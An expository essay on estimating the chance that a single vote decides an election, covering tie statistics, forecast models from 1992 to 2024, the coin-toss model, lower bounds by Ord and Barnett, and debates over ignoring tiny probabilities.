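In the published version, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) report that one of every 89,000 votes in congressional elections, and one of every 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote. The congressional figure comes entirely from the 1910 race. The state legislative figure seems to include votes for candidates who lost by one vote, and without those it would be about one in 26,000.

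Using more of the close races gives a better estimate. Mulligan and Hunter grouped elections by size and counted those decided by up to 100 votes in state races and up to 500 in House races. The chance that a vote makes or breaks a tie was about 2 divided by the number of votes cast, or 1 in 10,000 in a race with 20,000 votes. In the smallest House races, however, the chance rose with the number of votes. The rule describes ordinary contested elections, in which the winner typically led by more than 20 points.

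Mulligan and Hunter also read newspaper reports on all ten elections with an official tie or one-vote margin. The official result held up in only five. Later counts put the 1910 winner six votes ahead, and in a North Dakota senate race the other candidate won by six after a second recount. Fewer state races ended with a margin of one to four votes (29) than with a margin of 21 to 24 (46). Recounts may explain this by widening the closest margins. A vote can also affect who wins through a recount, so it loses less of its value than the scarcity of one-vote wins suggests.

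Newer counts include many more one-vote results. Lucas (2026) cites Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, which counted 660 elections between 2018 and 2025 with margins of fewer than 10 votes, including 94 decided by exactly one. If all margins from one to nine were equally likely, about 73 would have been decided by one vote. Estimating the number of one-vote results from the number of near-ties would therefore have given a figure about a fifth too low, which is a small error for such a simple method.

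There have been too few presidential elections for a direct count, and the electoral college adds a second condition. Gelman, King and Boscardin made a rough estimate by handling the two conditions separately, using a state with 2 million voters and 10 electoral votes as an example:

- In 18 percent of past state results, the Democrat's share of the vote was between 48 and 52 percent. Spreading that 18 percent evenly over the 80,000 possible totals in this range gives a chance of about 1 in 440,000 that a vote makes or breaks a tie in the state.
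- In 2 of the 11 presidential elections from 1948 to 1988, switching 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. Scaling this down to 10 electoral votes, and halving it because the voter is choosing between voting and abstaining, gives a chance of about 1 in 55 that the state decides the election.

Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 25 million. This is an average over close elections and landslides, and over states of every political leaning, so a voter in Ohio or Utah can't use it as her own chance this year.

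### What a forecast adds

To get a figure for each state, Gelman, King and Boscardin fitted a statistical model to state results from 1948 to 1988. Its inputs included polls from two months before each election, economic growth, the president's approval rating and each state's past votes. They also estimated the typical size of the model's forecast errors. National errors, which affect every state at once, had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. For regional errors it was 2.5 points, or 5 in the South, and for errors in single states it was 3.5.

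Because the states share errors, a tie in one state would imply something about the results in the others. For each state, Gelman, King and Boscardin added a tie to the data as if it had happened, then reran the model to see how often that state would decide the election.

For 1992, Gelman, King and Boscardin estimated the chance of a decisive vote at about 1 in 10 million in most states and 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont. The number of voters in a state made little difference, because a large state is less likely to be tied but has more electoral votes if it is. Closeness mattered far more. Their model gave similar figures for six of the nine earlier elections they examined, but only about 1 in hundreds of millions for the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984. The highest chances were around 1 in 1.5 million, in Nevada in 1960 and Alaska in 1976.

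### The calculation for 2008

Gelman, Silver and Edlin started from a forecast dated 24 October 2008, which Nate Silver, the founder of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, had based on state polls. They used it to simulate the election 10,000 times. Each simulation has a margin between Barack Obama and John McCain for every state and the District of Columbia, and includes a national swing that moves all the margins together. To turn percentages into votes, they raised each state's 2004 turnout by about 8 percent.

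They then worked out how often each state was necessary for an electoral college win. New Hampshire had 4 electoral votes, so it was necessary whenever the candidates were fewer than 4 electoral votes apart in the rest of the country. A gap of exactly 4 would let New Hampshire create a national tie, so they counted each of those simulations as half. New Hampshire was necessary in less than 1 percent of the simulations, and California, with 55 electoral votes, in 18 percent.

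Gelman, Silver and Edlin next estimated the chance of a tie in the state, using only the simulations in which the state was necessary. For New Hampshire, that left fewer than 100 simulated elections, too few to estimate a 1 in 70,000 chance by counting ties. They calculated the average and standard deviation of the state's margin in those simulations, drew a smooth curve with the same average and standard deviation, and read off its height at a margin of zero. They then multiplied the result by the chance that the state was necessary to get the chance of a decisive vote.

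The usual choice for such a curve is the normal distribution, which is bell-shaped and gives almost no probability to results far from the centre. Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom to allow for unanticipated shocks. It is also bell-shaped but has thicker tails, which get thinner as the degrees of freedom increase and the curve approaches the normal one. The two curves are almost equally high near the centre, but at six times the scale (the unit that sets the curve's width) from the centre, the t curve is about 200,000 times as high.

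The choice therefore matters little where polls show a close race and enormously where they don't. Gelman, Silver and Edlin give the chance of a decisive vote under both curves for three places:

| Place | Normal distribution | t distribution, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 32 million |
| Utah | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 1 in 5 billion |
| District of Columbia | 1 in 2 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 in 500 billion |

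The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at a rounded figure of about 1 in 10 million. According to the same paper, a campaign that turned out 1,000 more supporters in New Mexico would have had a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the presidency, or 1 in 6 million per vote. Winning over 500 of the other side's voters would have had the same effect.

Averaged over all voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote in 2008 was 1 in 60 million. Pew Research Center's *Electoral Participation in the 2008 Presidential Election* (2010) cites a Census Bureau figure of over 131 million voters that year, so the one-in-n baseline was about 1 in 131 million. The average voter had a little more than twice that chance, and a voter in New Mexico had about 13 times that chance. Few voters had a chance close to the average, because voters in a few states had most of the influence.

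Silver's forecast was accurate, missing the result by less than one percentage point in 22 states and by less than three in 39. That supports the figures for close states, where the estimate depends on how far polls usually miss. It provides very little evidence about the chance of a tie in Utah, which would have required a kind of miss nobody has observed.

### New Hampshire and California in 2016

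Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who posts online as pakremp, repeated the calculation on election day in 2016 with his own forecast. The last column of his figures is the product of the two factors, though not always exactly, because the figures are rounded.

| State | Chance that the state is necessary | Chance of a tie, if it is | Chance of a decisive vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
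| Colorado | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Texas | 11% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| New York | 22% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3 billion |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |

California was by far the most likely state to be necessary, because Hillary Clinton could seldom win without its 55 electoral votes. But her lead there was so large that a tie was extremely unlikely. New Hampshire was rarely necessary, but its electorate was small and evenly divided, so each voter there had about 7,000 times the influence of a voter in California.

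A vote in New Hampshire was also about ten times as likely to be decisive as in 2008. Most of the increase came from the closer national race, which made the state's electoral votes about six times as likely to be necessary for a win. The chance of a tie in the state, given that its electoral votes were necessary, less than doubled. A voter's chance of being decisive can therefore change a lot between elections even if her own state stays equally competitive.

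A reader commented on Gelman's post about these results that hacking, fraud or a terrorist attack was far more likely than a single vote to settle the election. Gelman replied that these possibilities hardly change the estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that such an event decides the result would lower the chance of a decisive vote from 1 in a million to 0.999 in a million. He thought it might fall to 0.9 in a million if such interference were more likely in a close race.

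### Pennsylvania in 2024

Forecasters have since made such estimates routinely. The Economist's 2020 forecast used the chance that a single voter casts the decisive ballot as one of two measures of a state's importance. In 2024, most attention went to Pennsylvania.

At the end of August that year, one analyst estimated the chance using Silver's latest model. Silver had reported that giving Kamala Harris one extra percentage point in Pennsylvania, and nothing elsewhere, raised her chance of winning the presidency from 47.7 to 49.6 percent. One point was about 68,000 votes. Dividing a gain of about 2 percentage points by 68,000 gives 1 in 3.4 million per vote. Combined with this estimate, Silver's index of how much votes in different states matter relative to each other gives about 1 in 6 million for a vote in a typical swing state and about 1 in 28 million for a vote picked at random from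 the whole country.

A week before the election, someone else estimated the chance at 1 in 874,000, almost four times as high. They ran a simple simulation of the Pennsylvania vote, with Harris expected to get 3.45 million votes and Donald Trump 3.48 million. About 6.5 percent of the results fell in a band 20,000 votes wide around a tie, so the chance of an exact tie was about 1 in 306,000. Multiplying that by a 35 percent chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election if tied gives 1 in 874,000.

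Most of the gap comes from how uncertain each forecast was about the margin in Pennsylvania. The standard deviation was 5.3 points, or about 360,000 votes, in Silver's forecast, compared with about 120,000 votes in the simple simulation. A distribution a third as wide is about three times as high at the centre, so a tie is about three times as likely. The remaining difference comes from the chance that a tied Pennsylvania would decide the election, which was 25 to 30 percent in Silver's model.

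Part of the difference in uncertainty comes from timing, since in August opinion could still change before election day. When the analyst who had used Silver's model repeated the estimate a week before the election, the result was also about 1 in 1 million. Gelman, King and Boscardin had described this effect, in which better information lowers the chance of a tie in most states but raises it in a state that still looks evenly divided.

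The estimate of 1 in 874,000 looks too high, though not absurdly so, because it relies on a forecast that seems too narrow. A standard deviation of 120,000 votes in the margin is less than one percentage point of vote share, and Gelman, King and Boscardin doubted that anyone could forecast an election to within two points. With a limit of two points and the same 35 percent, the chance in Pennsylvania would be at most about 1 in 2 million.

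The result could not show whether either forecast was too narrow or too wide, because testing that takes many elections. With 99 percent of the votes counted, Trump led by about 129,000 votes, which was less than one standard deviation from either forecast's prediction.

The opposite error is to infer much larger chances from how close recent elections were. In 2020, fewer than 43,000 more votes for Trump, divided between Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, would have kept him in office. An estimate of something like 1 in 100,000 for each swing-state vote would still be too high, because the analyst put the chance of another election that close at only 20 to 25 percent, and nobody knows beforehand which states will decide it. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight rated votes in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire as the most valuable, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

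### Competitive states and safe states

The figures for competitive states are fairly robust. Researchers using different models put the chance between about 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million, and much of that range reflects real differences between elections. A voter can also check the order of magnitude without a model. If either candidate could win Pennsylvania by up to five points, there are about 680,000 possible margins. If a tie there has a 30 percent chance of deciding the election, her chance is about 1 in 2.3 million. Gelman called figures of this size "pretty solid" because one can reach them by counting the realistic results in a state.

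He called the figures of around 1 in a billion "speculative and model dependent". Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman, in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, explain why better data would not help much. A month before the 2020 election, their model forecast that Trump would get 33 percent of the vote in California. They could estimate his chance of reaching 35 percent, because forecasts often miss by two points. But no state similar to California had ever moved close to 50 percent, so they had no near-ties to count, and any estimate would depend on the shape they chose for the tail of the forecast distribution.

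They found a similar problem in how their model linked the states. Joe Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of their 40,000 simulations, and he won the presidency in all 13,789. Taken literally, this meant Trump could not win without Ohio. They suspected that the model was too confident and considered giving it thicker tails. FiveThirtyEight's model had much thicker tails, which gave Biden about a 3 percent chance of winning Alabama. Morris and colleagues thought this was too high. Betting markets are no better guide to unlikely results. In 2008, Intrade prices implied a 3 percent chance that McCain would win the District of Columbia, which Gelman, Silver and Edlin called ridiculous.

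The uncertainty about safe states can change whether a vote seems worth casting. Suppose again that the better president is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans. In Pennsylvania, a vote is worth about $97,000 to others if the chance is 1 in 3.4 million and about $380,000 if it is 1 in 874,000, so the trip to the polls is worthwhile under either model. In Utah in 2008, a vote is worth $66 under the t distribution, which is enough to justify the trip for many people, but only a small fraction of a cent under the normal distribution.

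For the District of Columbia, even the more generous curve gives only 66 cents, so a voter there can be fairly sure that her presidential vote isn't worth an hour of her time for its effect on the winner. But Brennan and Freiman's figure of 1 in 240 trillion for 2020 isn't a measurement. Forecasts can show that a voter's chance is far lower in safe states than in Pennsylvania, but not whether it is a thousand or a billion times lower.

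## Why simple models of an election disagree so widely

Researchers who use polls and past results usually agree on the chance of a decisive vote in a swing state to within a factor of about ten, but theorists who start from a simple model of how people vote have disagreed far more. For an electorate the size of the American one in 2004, theorists using the same model have put the chance at about 1 in 14,000 and at less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, because one input differed by half a percentage point.

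### The coin-toss model

The coin-toss model treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin that lands on X with probability p. If n other people vote and n is even, the chance that they split in half is approximately

√(2 / πn) × (4p(1 − p))^(n/2)

The first factor falls slowly as the electorate grows. The second equals 1 if the coin is fair, because 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. If the coin is even slightly biased, 4p(1 − p) is a little below 1, and raising it to the power of half the number of voters gives a tiny number.

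According to *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose defined a voter's power in 1946 as the chance that her vote would swing a decision if everybody else chose yes or no by an independent toss of a fair coin. In a large electorate of n voters, that chance is about 0.8/√n. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) applied the same idea to the Electoral College and concluded that the system gives voters in large states too much power. A state's electoral votes grow roughly in proportion to its population, while in this model a voter's chance of deciding the state shrinks only with the square root of the population. Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to compare voting rules, not forecast elections, so they left out polls and past results.

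Jason Brennan modeled each voter as a biased coin in *The Ethics of Voting*. He imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, a sum that Reason (2012) attributes to an extra 0.25 percent of economic growth in one year. With 122,293,322 voters, each 50.5 percent likely to support her, a vote for her would be worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. When Barnett reran the example with a fair coin, its value rose to more than $1 million.

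A smaller electorate makes the comparison easier to follow. These are the chances that a vote makes or breaks a tie when a million other people vote:

| Each voter's chance of picking X | Chance of a decisive vote |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50 percent | 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 50.5 percent | 1.5 in 10²⁵ |
| Unknown, but equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent | 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, people still toss coins, but nobody knows how biased the coins are. Over a million tosses, X's share ends up very close to the bias, so the chance is the same as with a flat forecast from 45 to 55 percent. If the bias could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, every total from zero to a million would be equally likely, and the chance would fall to the one-in-n baseline.

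This correction is older than Brennan's example. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi credit it to Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), who let the bias vary and found that the chance of a decisive vote is proportional to 1/n.

### Known odds and independent voters

Brennan's calculation goes wrong because it treats the 50.5 percent as known exactly. If each of a million voters independently had a 50.5 percent chance of choosing X, X would get between 50.4 and 50.6 percent of the vote about 95 times in 100. No poll is accurate enough to justify a range that narrow. A tie would be ten standard deviations from the expected result, and about 110 in Brennan's much larger electorate. Ord objects that Brennan in effect assumes a close result that isn't a tie, and then finds that a tie is very unlikely.

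The same assumption practically rules out upsets, so a candidate with a one-point lead in the polls would be almost certain to win. Barnett calculates that among 500,000 voters, an underdog with 49.5 percent support would have less than a 1 in a trillion chance of winning or tying. In Brennan's example, an upset is about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row.

The model also assumes that voters are independent. Penrose's square-root rule depends on the same assumption, as Kirsch (2006) notes in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*. In real elections, a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction. An unknown bias has a similar effect, because if X does better than expected among the first thousand voters, X will probably do so among the rest too.

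Researchers can test whether votes are independent by comparing large electorates with small ones. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If California behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi looked for this pattern in state results from the presidential elections of 1960 to 2000. Under the coin-toss model, the typical percentage margin should shrink in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. The best fit was n^−0.16, so margins shrank much less with size than the model predicts.

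They then removed the national swings from the data and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, so that neighbouring districts no longer moved together. The best fit became n^−0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts. This is strong evidence that shared swings explain why the model fails.

The fair-coin model overestimates the chance of a decisive vote in large electorates. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that with a million voters, the model implies a typical margin of about a tenth of a percentage point. Most large elections have much wider margins.

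The problem remains with three or more candidates. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, studied such elections, allowing people's underlying preferences to be related but assuming that the random part of each vote is independent. Under many common voting rules, a tie was either impossible or had a probability that fell exponentially, or only as a power of n, as the number of voters, n, grew. A small change in the assumed preferences can move an election from one of these cases to another.

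### The tie in Nunawading

Ord cites the 1985 election for the upper house of the Australian state of Victoria as evidence against Brennan's model. The state had 2,461,708 voters, and according to Ord, one more vote for either party in Nunawading Province would have given that party control of the house.

Bob Ives of the Labor Party and Rosemary Varty of the Liberal Party did tie, with 54,821 votes each, and the returning officer drew Ives's name from a ballot box. But Ord's description is only half right. According to Museum of Lost's *The Tied Election*, Labor held 22 of the other 43 seats, and the Liberals and their allies held 21. One more vote for Ives would have given Labor a majority, while one more for Varty would have split the house evenly.

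One more vote might not have settled the election, because officials had excluded 44 disputed ballots. In her first speech to the house, Varty quoted the judge who declared the election void because of "errors and omissions by electoral officers". She comfortably won the new election in August. A one-vote lead in March could also have ended up in court, so an extra vote would have improved one side's chances, as it does in a recount.

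The tie is also weaker evidence against the coin-toss model than Ord suggests. It took place among about 110,000 voters in one province. With a 50.5 percent coin, the model gives an electorate of that size a 1 in 100,000 chance of a tie, which is low but not absurd given how many elections are held worldwide. The chance falls to an absurd level, about 2 in 10⁵⁷, only if all of Victoria is treated as a single electorate. Ordinary upsets are better evidence against the model because they happen regularly, and the model practically rules them out in large electorates.

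### Ord's lower bound

Ord found a way to put a floor under the chance of a decisive vote without modelling individual voters. He assumes only that the distribution over X's share of the vote is single-peaked. Let n be the number of other voters, which is even, and let u be the underdog's chance of winning outright. The proof has four steps:

1. The peak cannot be on both sides of 50 percent, so at least one side does not contain it.
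2. On that side, results never become less likely as they get closer to 50 percent. A tie is therefore at least as likely as any single result on that side.
3. That side contains n/2 possible results, and the same candidate wins in all of them. Their probabilities add up to that candidate's chance of winning, which is at least u.
4. The average probability of those results is therefore at least u divided by n/2. A tie is at least as likely as the average, so

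chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2u / n

If the underdog has an even chance of winning, the floor on the chance of casting the decisive vote is the one-in-n baseline. If she has a 10 percent chance of winning, the floor is a fifth of the baseline, or 1 in 5 million among a million voters. The chance of casting the decisive vote falls as low as the floor only if the underdog, when she wins, is as likely to get 99 percent of the vote as 51 percent. In real elections, it is almost always higher than the floor.

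The bound applies to a person's own beliefs as well as to a forecaster's model. Someone who gives the underdog a 10 percent chance of winning, and whose probability distribution over results has a single peak, cannot consistently put the chance of a decisive vote at 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹.

Ord also extends the bound to other voting rules. If a proposal needs a share m of the vote to pass, such as two-thirds, the floor is u/(nm), where u is the chance of the less likely outcome. For a parliament with equal constituencies, he applies the bound once to the voter's constituency and once to the parliament. Suppose the local underdog has a 25 percent chance of winning and, if the constituency is tied, the national underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning. With n₁ voters in each of n₂ constituencies, the floor is 1/(10 × n₁ × n₂), or about a tenth of the baseline. The Electoral College needs a more specific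 model because states have different numbers of electoral votes.

### Barnett's stronger bound

Barnett developed a similar argument independently and reached a floor five times as high:

chance of a decisive vote ≥ 10u / N

Here N is the number of citizens, all of whom he assumes will vote, and u is the chance of an upset, meaning that the favourite fails to win a majority of the other votes. He assumes that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share, which is slightly weaker than assuming a single peak. But he also assumes that, in an upset, there is at least an even chance that the favourite finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

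Suppose a million other people vote and the chance of an upset is 10 percent. By the added assumption, there is at least a 5 percent chance that the favourite gets between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible totals, and a tie is at least as likely as any other, so the chance of a tie is at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or about 1 in a million. Ord's lower bound is smaller because he allows the probability of an upset to be spread over 500,000 totals.

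To support the assumption, Barnett looked at US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 and found twelve in which the leader in the polling average lost. The margin was under ten points in all of them except Kansas in 2014. Twelve races is a small sample, but if only half of all upsets were that narrow, at least eleven out of twelve would be narrow by chance about once in 300 tries.

The table shows both floors for a million voters. The last column gives the chance under a bell-shaped forecast of X's share with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

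| Underdog's chance of winning | Ord's floor | Barnett's floor | Bell-shaped forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 171,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, Barnett's floor just meets his chances condition. Ord's floor is a fifth of what the condition requires, so the average benefit per citizen would have to be five times as large to justify voting. The bell-shaped forecast gives a chance of casting the decisive vote that is about six times Barnett's floor and 29 times Ord's. A voter who distrusts forecasters can still use the floors without accepting any particular forecast.

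### Gaps at 50 percent

Both proofs fail if a tie is less likely than the results on either side of it. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It May Seem*, argue that this may be fairly common. They accept that upsets are usually narrow, but offer four cases in which a candidate called Daisy polls at 52 percent and is more likely to end up with 48 percent than with 50:

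- Pollsters may have missed a group that is hard to reach. If they have reached it, Daisy will get about 52 percent, and if not, about 48.
- A terrorist attack just before the election may move 4 percent of voters from Daisy to her rival.
- A religious or community leader, whom they call the Guru, controls 4 percent of the vote and may switch sides.
- News that the race is close may bring out supporters of her rival who usually stay at home.

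In each case, two results are likely and the results between them are unlikely. Shared swings, which make Brennan's tiny figure untenable, can therefore also weaken Barnett's argument.

Liron and Enoch show that each of these things can happen. In 2016, for example, some American polls included too few white voters without degrees, and there was a late swing to Donald Trump. This is evidence of polling errors and late swings, but not of a gap at 50 percent. They also cite Nate Silver's 2014 Senate forecast, in which the Republicans were less likely to win 51 seats than 49, 50 or 52. But a forecast of how many seats a party will win can have gaps even if the forecast for every race is single-peaked. Liron and Enoch acknowledge that they have no evidence of how often such gaps occur.

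The size of the gap depends on how accurately someone who knew the Guru's choice could predict the result. Suppose Daisy's share would follow a bell curve centred on 52 percent if he stays with her and on 48 percent if he leaves. If each curve has a standard deviation of one point, the chance of a tie is still 5.4/n, more than five times the baseline. With a standard deviation of half a point, the chance drops to about 0.03/n. At two points, the curves overlap so much that the gap disappears, leaving a single peak. Since forecasts usually miss by about two points or more, a 4 percent bloc is probably too small to matter in most large elections.

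A larger bloc can make a decisive vote much less likely. Suppose the Guru controls 10 percent of the vote, and Daisy will get about 55 or 45 percent depending on whether he stays or leaves. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points around either result, the chance of casting the decisive vote is only 0.1/n. If he is equally likely to stay or leave, each candidate has an even chance of winning, and both lower bounds are too high. Such gaps are a greater concern where a few actors control much of the outcome, as AI companies and governments do.

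### When the bound survives

Barnett replied to Liron and Enoch in correspondence that voters seldom know where the gaps are. A bloc that makes a tie less likely in one race can make it more likely in another. If Daisy polled at 54 percent and the Guru's defection could take away four points, it would put her at 50.

A voter who is unsure where Daisy stands should average over the possibilities. Suppose Daisy's support with the Guru's backing is equally likely to be 50, 52 or 54 percent, and the Guru has an even chance of leaving her. Even if the forecast is accurate to half a point in each case, the chance of a tie averages about 27/n. A tie is very unlikely in the 52 percent case, but this hardly affects the result because the other two cases contribute enough to keep the average high.

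Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about gaps may differ in kind from ordinary uncertainty about who will win, so a voter may not be entitled to combine the two. They don't explain why someone deciding whether to vote should keep them apart. Their stronger point is that voters sometimes have specific information about their own election. A voter who knows that a large bloc will vote together, and that the result won't be near 50 percent whichever way the bloc votes, should not use the bound as it stands.

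Ord had already described a way to handle such cases. Suppose a voter expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom, and the favourite, whoever it is, will have a 95 percent chance of winning. Her overall distribution has two peaks, but the bound still holds in each scenario. The underdog has a 5 percent chance either way, so her chance of casting the decisive vote is at least 1/(10n). In general, a voter can calculate 2u/n separately for each scenario and average the results, as long as the distribution within each scenario has a single peak.

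This gives a valid but very low floor for the Guru example. With a standard deviation of one point, the candidate who is behind has only a 2.3 percent chance of winning once the Guru has decided, so the floor is about 0.05/n, compared with the true chance of 5.4/n. Where there may be a gap, the floor is high enough to rule out figures like Brennan's but may be too low to show that voting is worthwhile.

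In a discussion on Gelman's blog, a reader objected that no theorem could guarantee a chance of 1/n, because an intelligence officer might discover that foreign agents had rigged the count. Gelman added that the chance of a tie in California is much lower than 1 in 20 million. Both examples are consistent with Ord's formula, which gives a minimum chance of a tie, 2u/n, where u is the underdog's chance of winning. In California u is almost zero, so the minimum is tiny too. In a rigged election, the minimum still holds if u is the underdog's chance of getting more votes, but a tie no longer gives anyone a decisive vote.

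### Uncertainty near the line

The chance of a decisive vote depends on the height of the forecast curve at 50 percent, so it is very sensitive to how uncertain the forecast is. The table shows the effect of varying the width of a bell-curve forecast for X's share when a million people vote.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | X expected to get 50% | X expected to get 50.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points (as in the coin-toss model) | 1 in 1,250 | 1.5 in 10²⁵ |
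| 0.1 points | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 670 million |
| 0.5 points | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 point | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 2 points | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 5 points | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 126,000 |

With a standard deviation of two points, the chance of casting the decisive vote is almost the same whether X's expected share is 50 percent or 50.5 percent. More uncertainty lowers the chance in a race this close but raises it in a one-sided race. If X's expected share is 60 percent, the chance is about 1 in 13 billion with a standard deviation of two points and 1 in 930,000 with a standard deviation of five.

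## Whether very small chances may be ignored

A swing-state voter can accept that her chance of casting the decisive vote is 1 in 10 million and still treat it as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces this approach to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in the eighteenth century to solve a puzzle about gambling. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to her expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so they are infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. If the player ignores every result less likely than 1 in 10,000, only games of up to 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13.

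The same rule allows Pascal to refuse to pay his mugger. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. Smith (2014) defends a weaker view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, that a rational person may do this but doesn't have to. If either view covers a chance of 1 in 10 million, a voter can stay at home without disputing anyone's estimate.

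### Proposed cut-offs

The French naturalist Buffon based his cut-off on what people actually fear. In his 1777 work, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he observed that a healthy man of 56 does not fear dying within the next 24 hours, although the odds against it in the mortality tables are only 10,189 to 1. He concluded that a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should not move anyone to hope or fear. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, objected in a letter that the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, and suggested 1 in 100,000 instead.

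The table compares these cut-offs and two later ones that Kosonen reports with the chance of a decisive vote in a swing state and the illustrative chance for one career in AI safety.

| Proposed by | Cut-off | Basis | Vote (1 in 10 million) | Career (1 in 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's risk of dying today | Ignored | Ignored |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | The same risk for a healthy man | Ignored | Ignored |
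| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference in daily risk between men aged 47 and 37 | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row | Counted | Counted |

Someone who wanted to count the career's chance but ignore the vote's would need a cut-off between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. None of the four cut-offs falls in that range, so anyone who adopts one of them has to count both chances or ignore both.

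Monton's cut-off excludes neither. It does exclude the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, whose chance of delivering is 1 in 10 quadrillion, but a swing-state voter's chance of being decisive is 200 million times the cut-off. Even the 1 in 240 trillion that Brennan and Freiman gave for a voter in Washington, DC, is above it. Smith names no fixed cut-off. His permission to ignore small chances may not apply to elections at all because, as Kosonen notes, he may not extend it to choices with only finitely many possible outcomes.

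Only the older cut-offs threaten the case for voting, and Buffon's argument for his is weak because it depends on the choice of a single day. Over a year, the same man's risk of dying is about 1 in 28, and he would be foolish not to make a will. Buffon also considered the objection that someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, in case he dies. He replied that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, not out of fear. But the note could hardly reassure the owner if the chance of a sudden death were really zero. A chance that a person may reasonably ignore for herself can still matter when other people would bear the loss, and the voter in this argument is acting for others.

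Monton thinks the cut-off is subjective, within reason. Kosonen finds that plausible for choices about one's own life but less so in ethics. A subjective cut-off might excuse someone for not voting, but it couldn't show that her neighbour is wrong to vote.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a reason to ignore very small chances that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Evidence is often too coarse to pin down the probability of a very unlikely event, and it can then be sensible to round the probability down to zero. This applies to a presidential vote in Utah, where estimates of the chance of casting the decisive vote in the same election differ by a factor of 200,000, but not to one in a swing state, where different methods roughly agree. An AI safety researcher also has only coarse evidence about her chance of averting a catastrophe, but if that evidence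 can't distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 10,000, it can't show that the chance is small enough to round down.

### Deciding what to ignore

The simplest version of the rule is to drop every outcome below the cut-off, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and choose the option with the highest expected value. The result depends on how finely a person divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, since the player can lose at most a dollar. But if the range is wide enough, every payout falls below the cut-off, so the rule drops them all and leaves nothing to evaluate.

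The same problem arises in elections. In the example with a million voters and a flat forecast from 45 to 55 percent, each possible total has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Buffon's cut-off would rule out every total, including those at which X wins.

Grouping the totals by who wins is the obvious remedy, but then the rule no longer ignores the vote. If X has an even chance of winning and one more vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the winner, the vote raises X's chance from 50 percent to 50.00001 percent. Neither figure is near a cut-off, so the rule doesn't discard any outcome, and the vote keeps its full expected value.

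A person can ignore her vote only if she applies the cut-off to the chance that she makes a difference. She sorts the possibilities into three groups: X loses whatever she does, her vote changes the winner, or X wins whatever she does. If she drops the second group, the only difference voting makes is the hour it takes. Kosonen applies the same sorting to a $10,000 gift to AI safety, using Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a 1 in 10 billion chance that the gift makes a difference. If the donor's cut-off is higher than that, the gift is worth nothing to her, and she prefers a malaria charity that is sure to save two lives.

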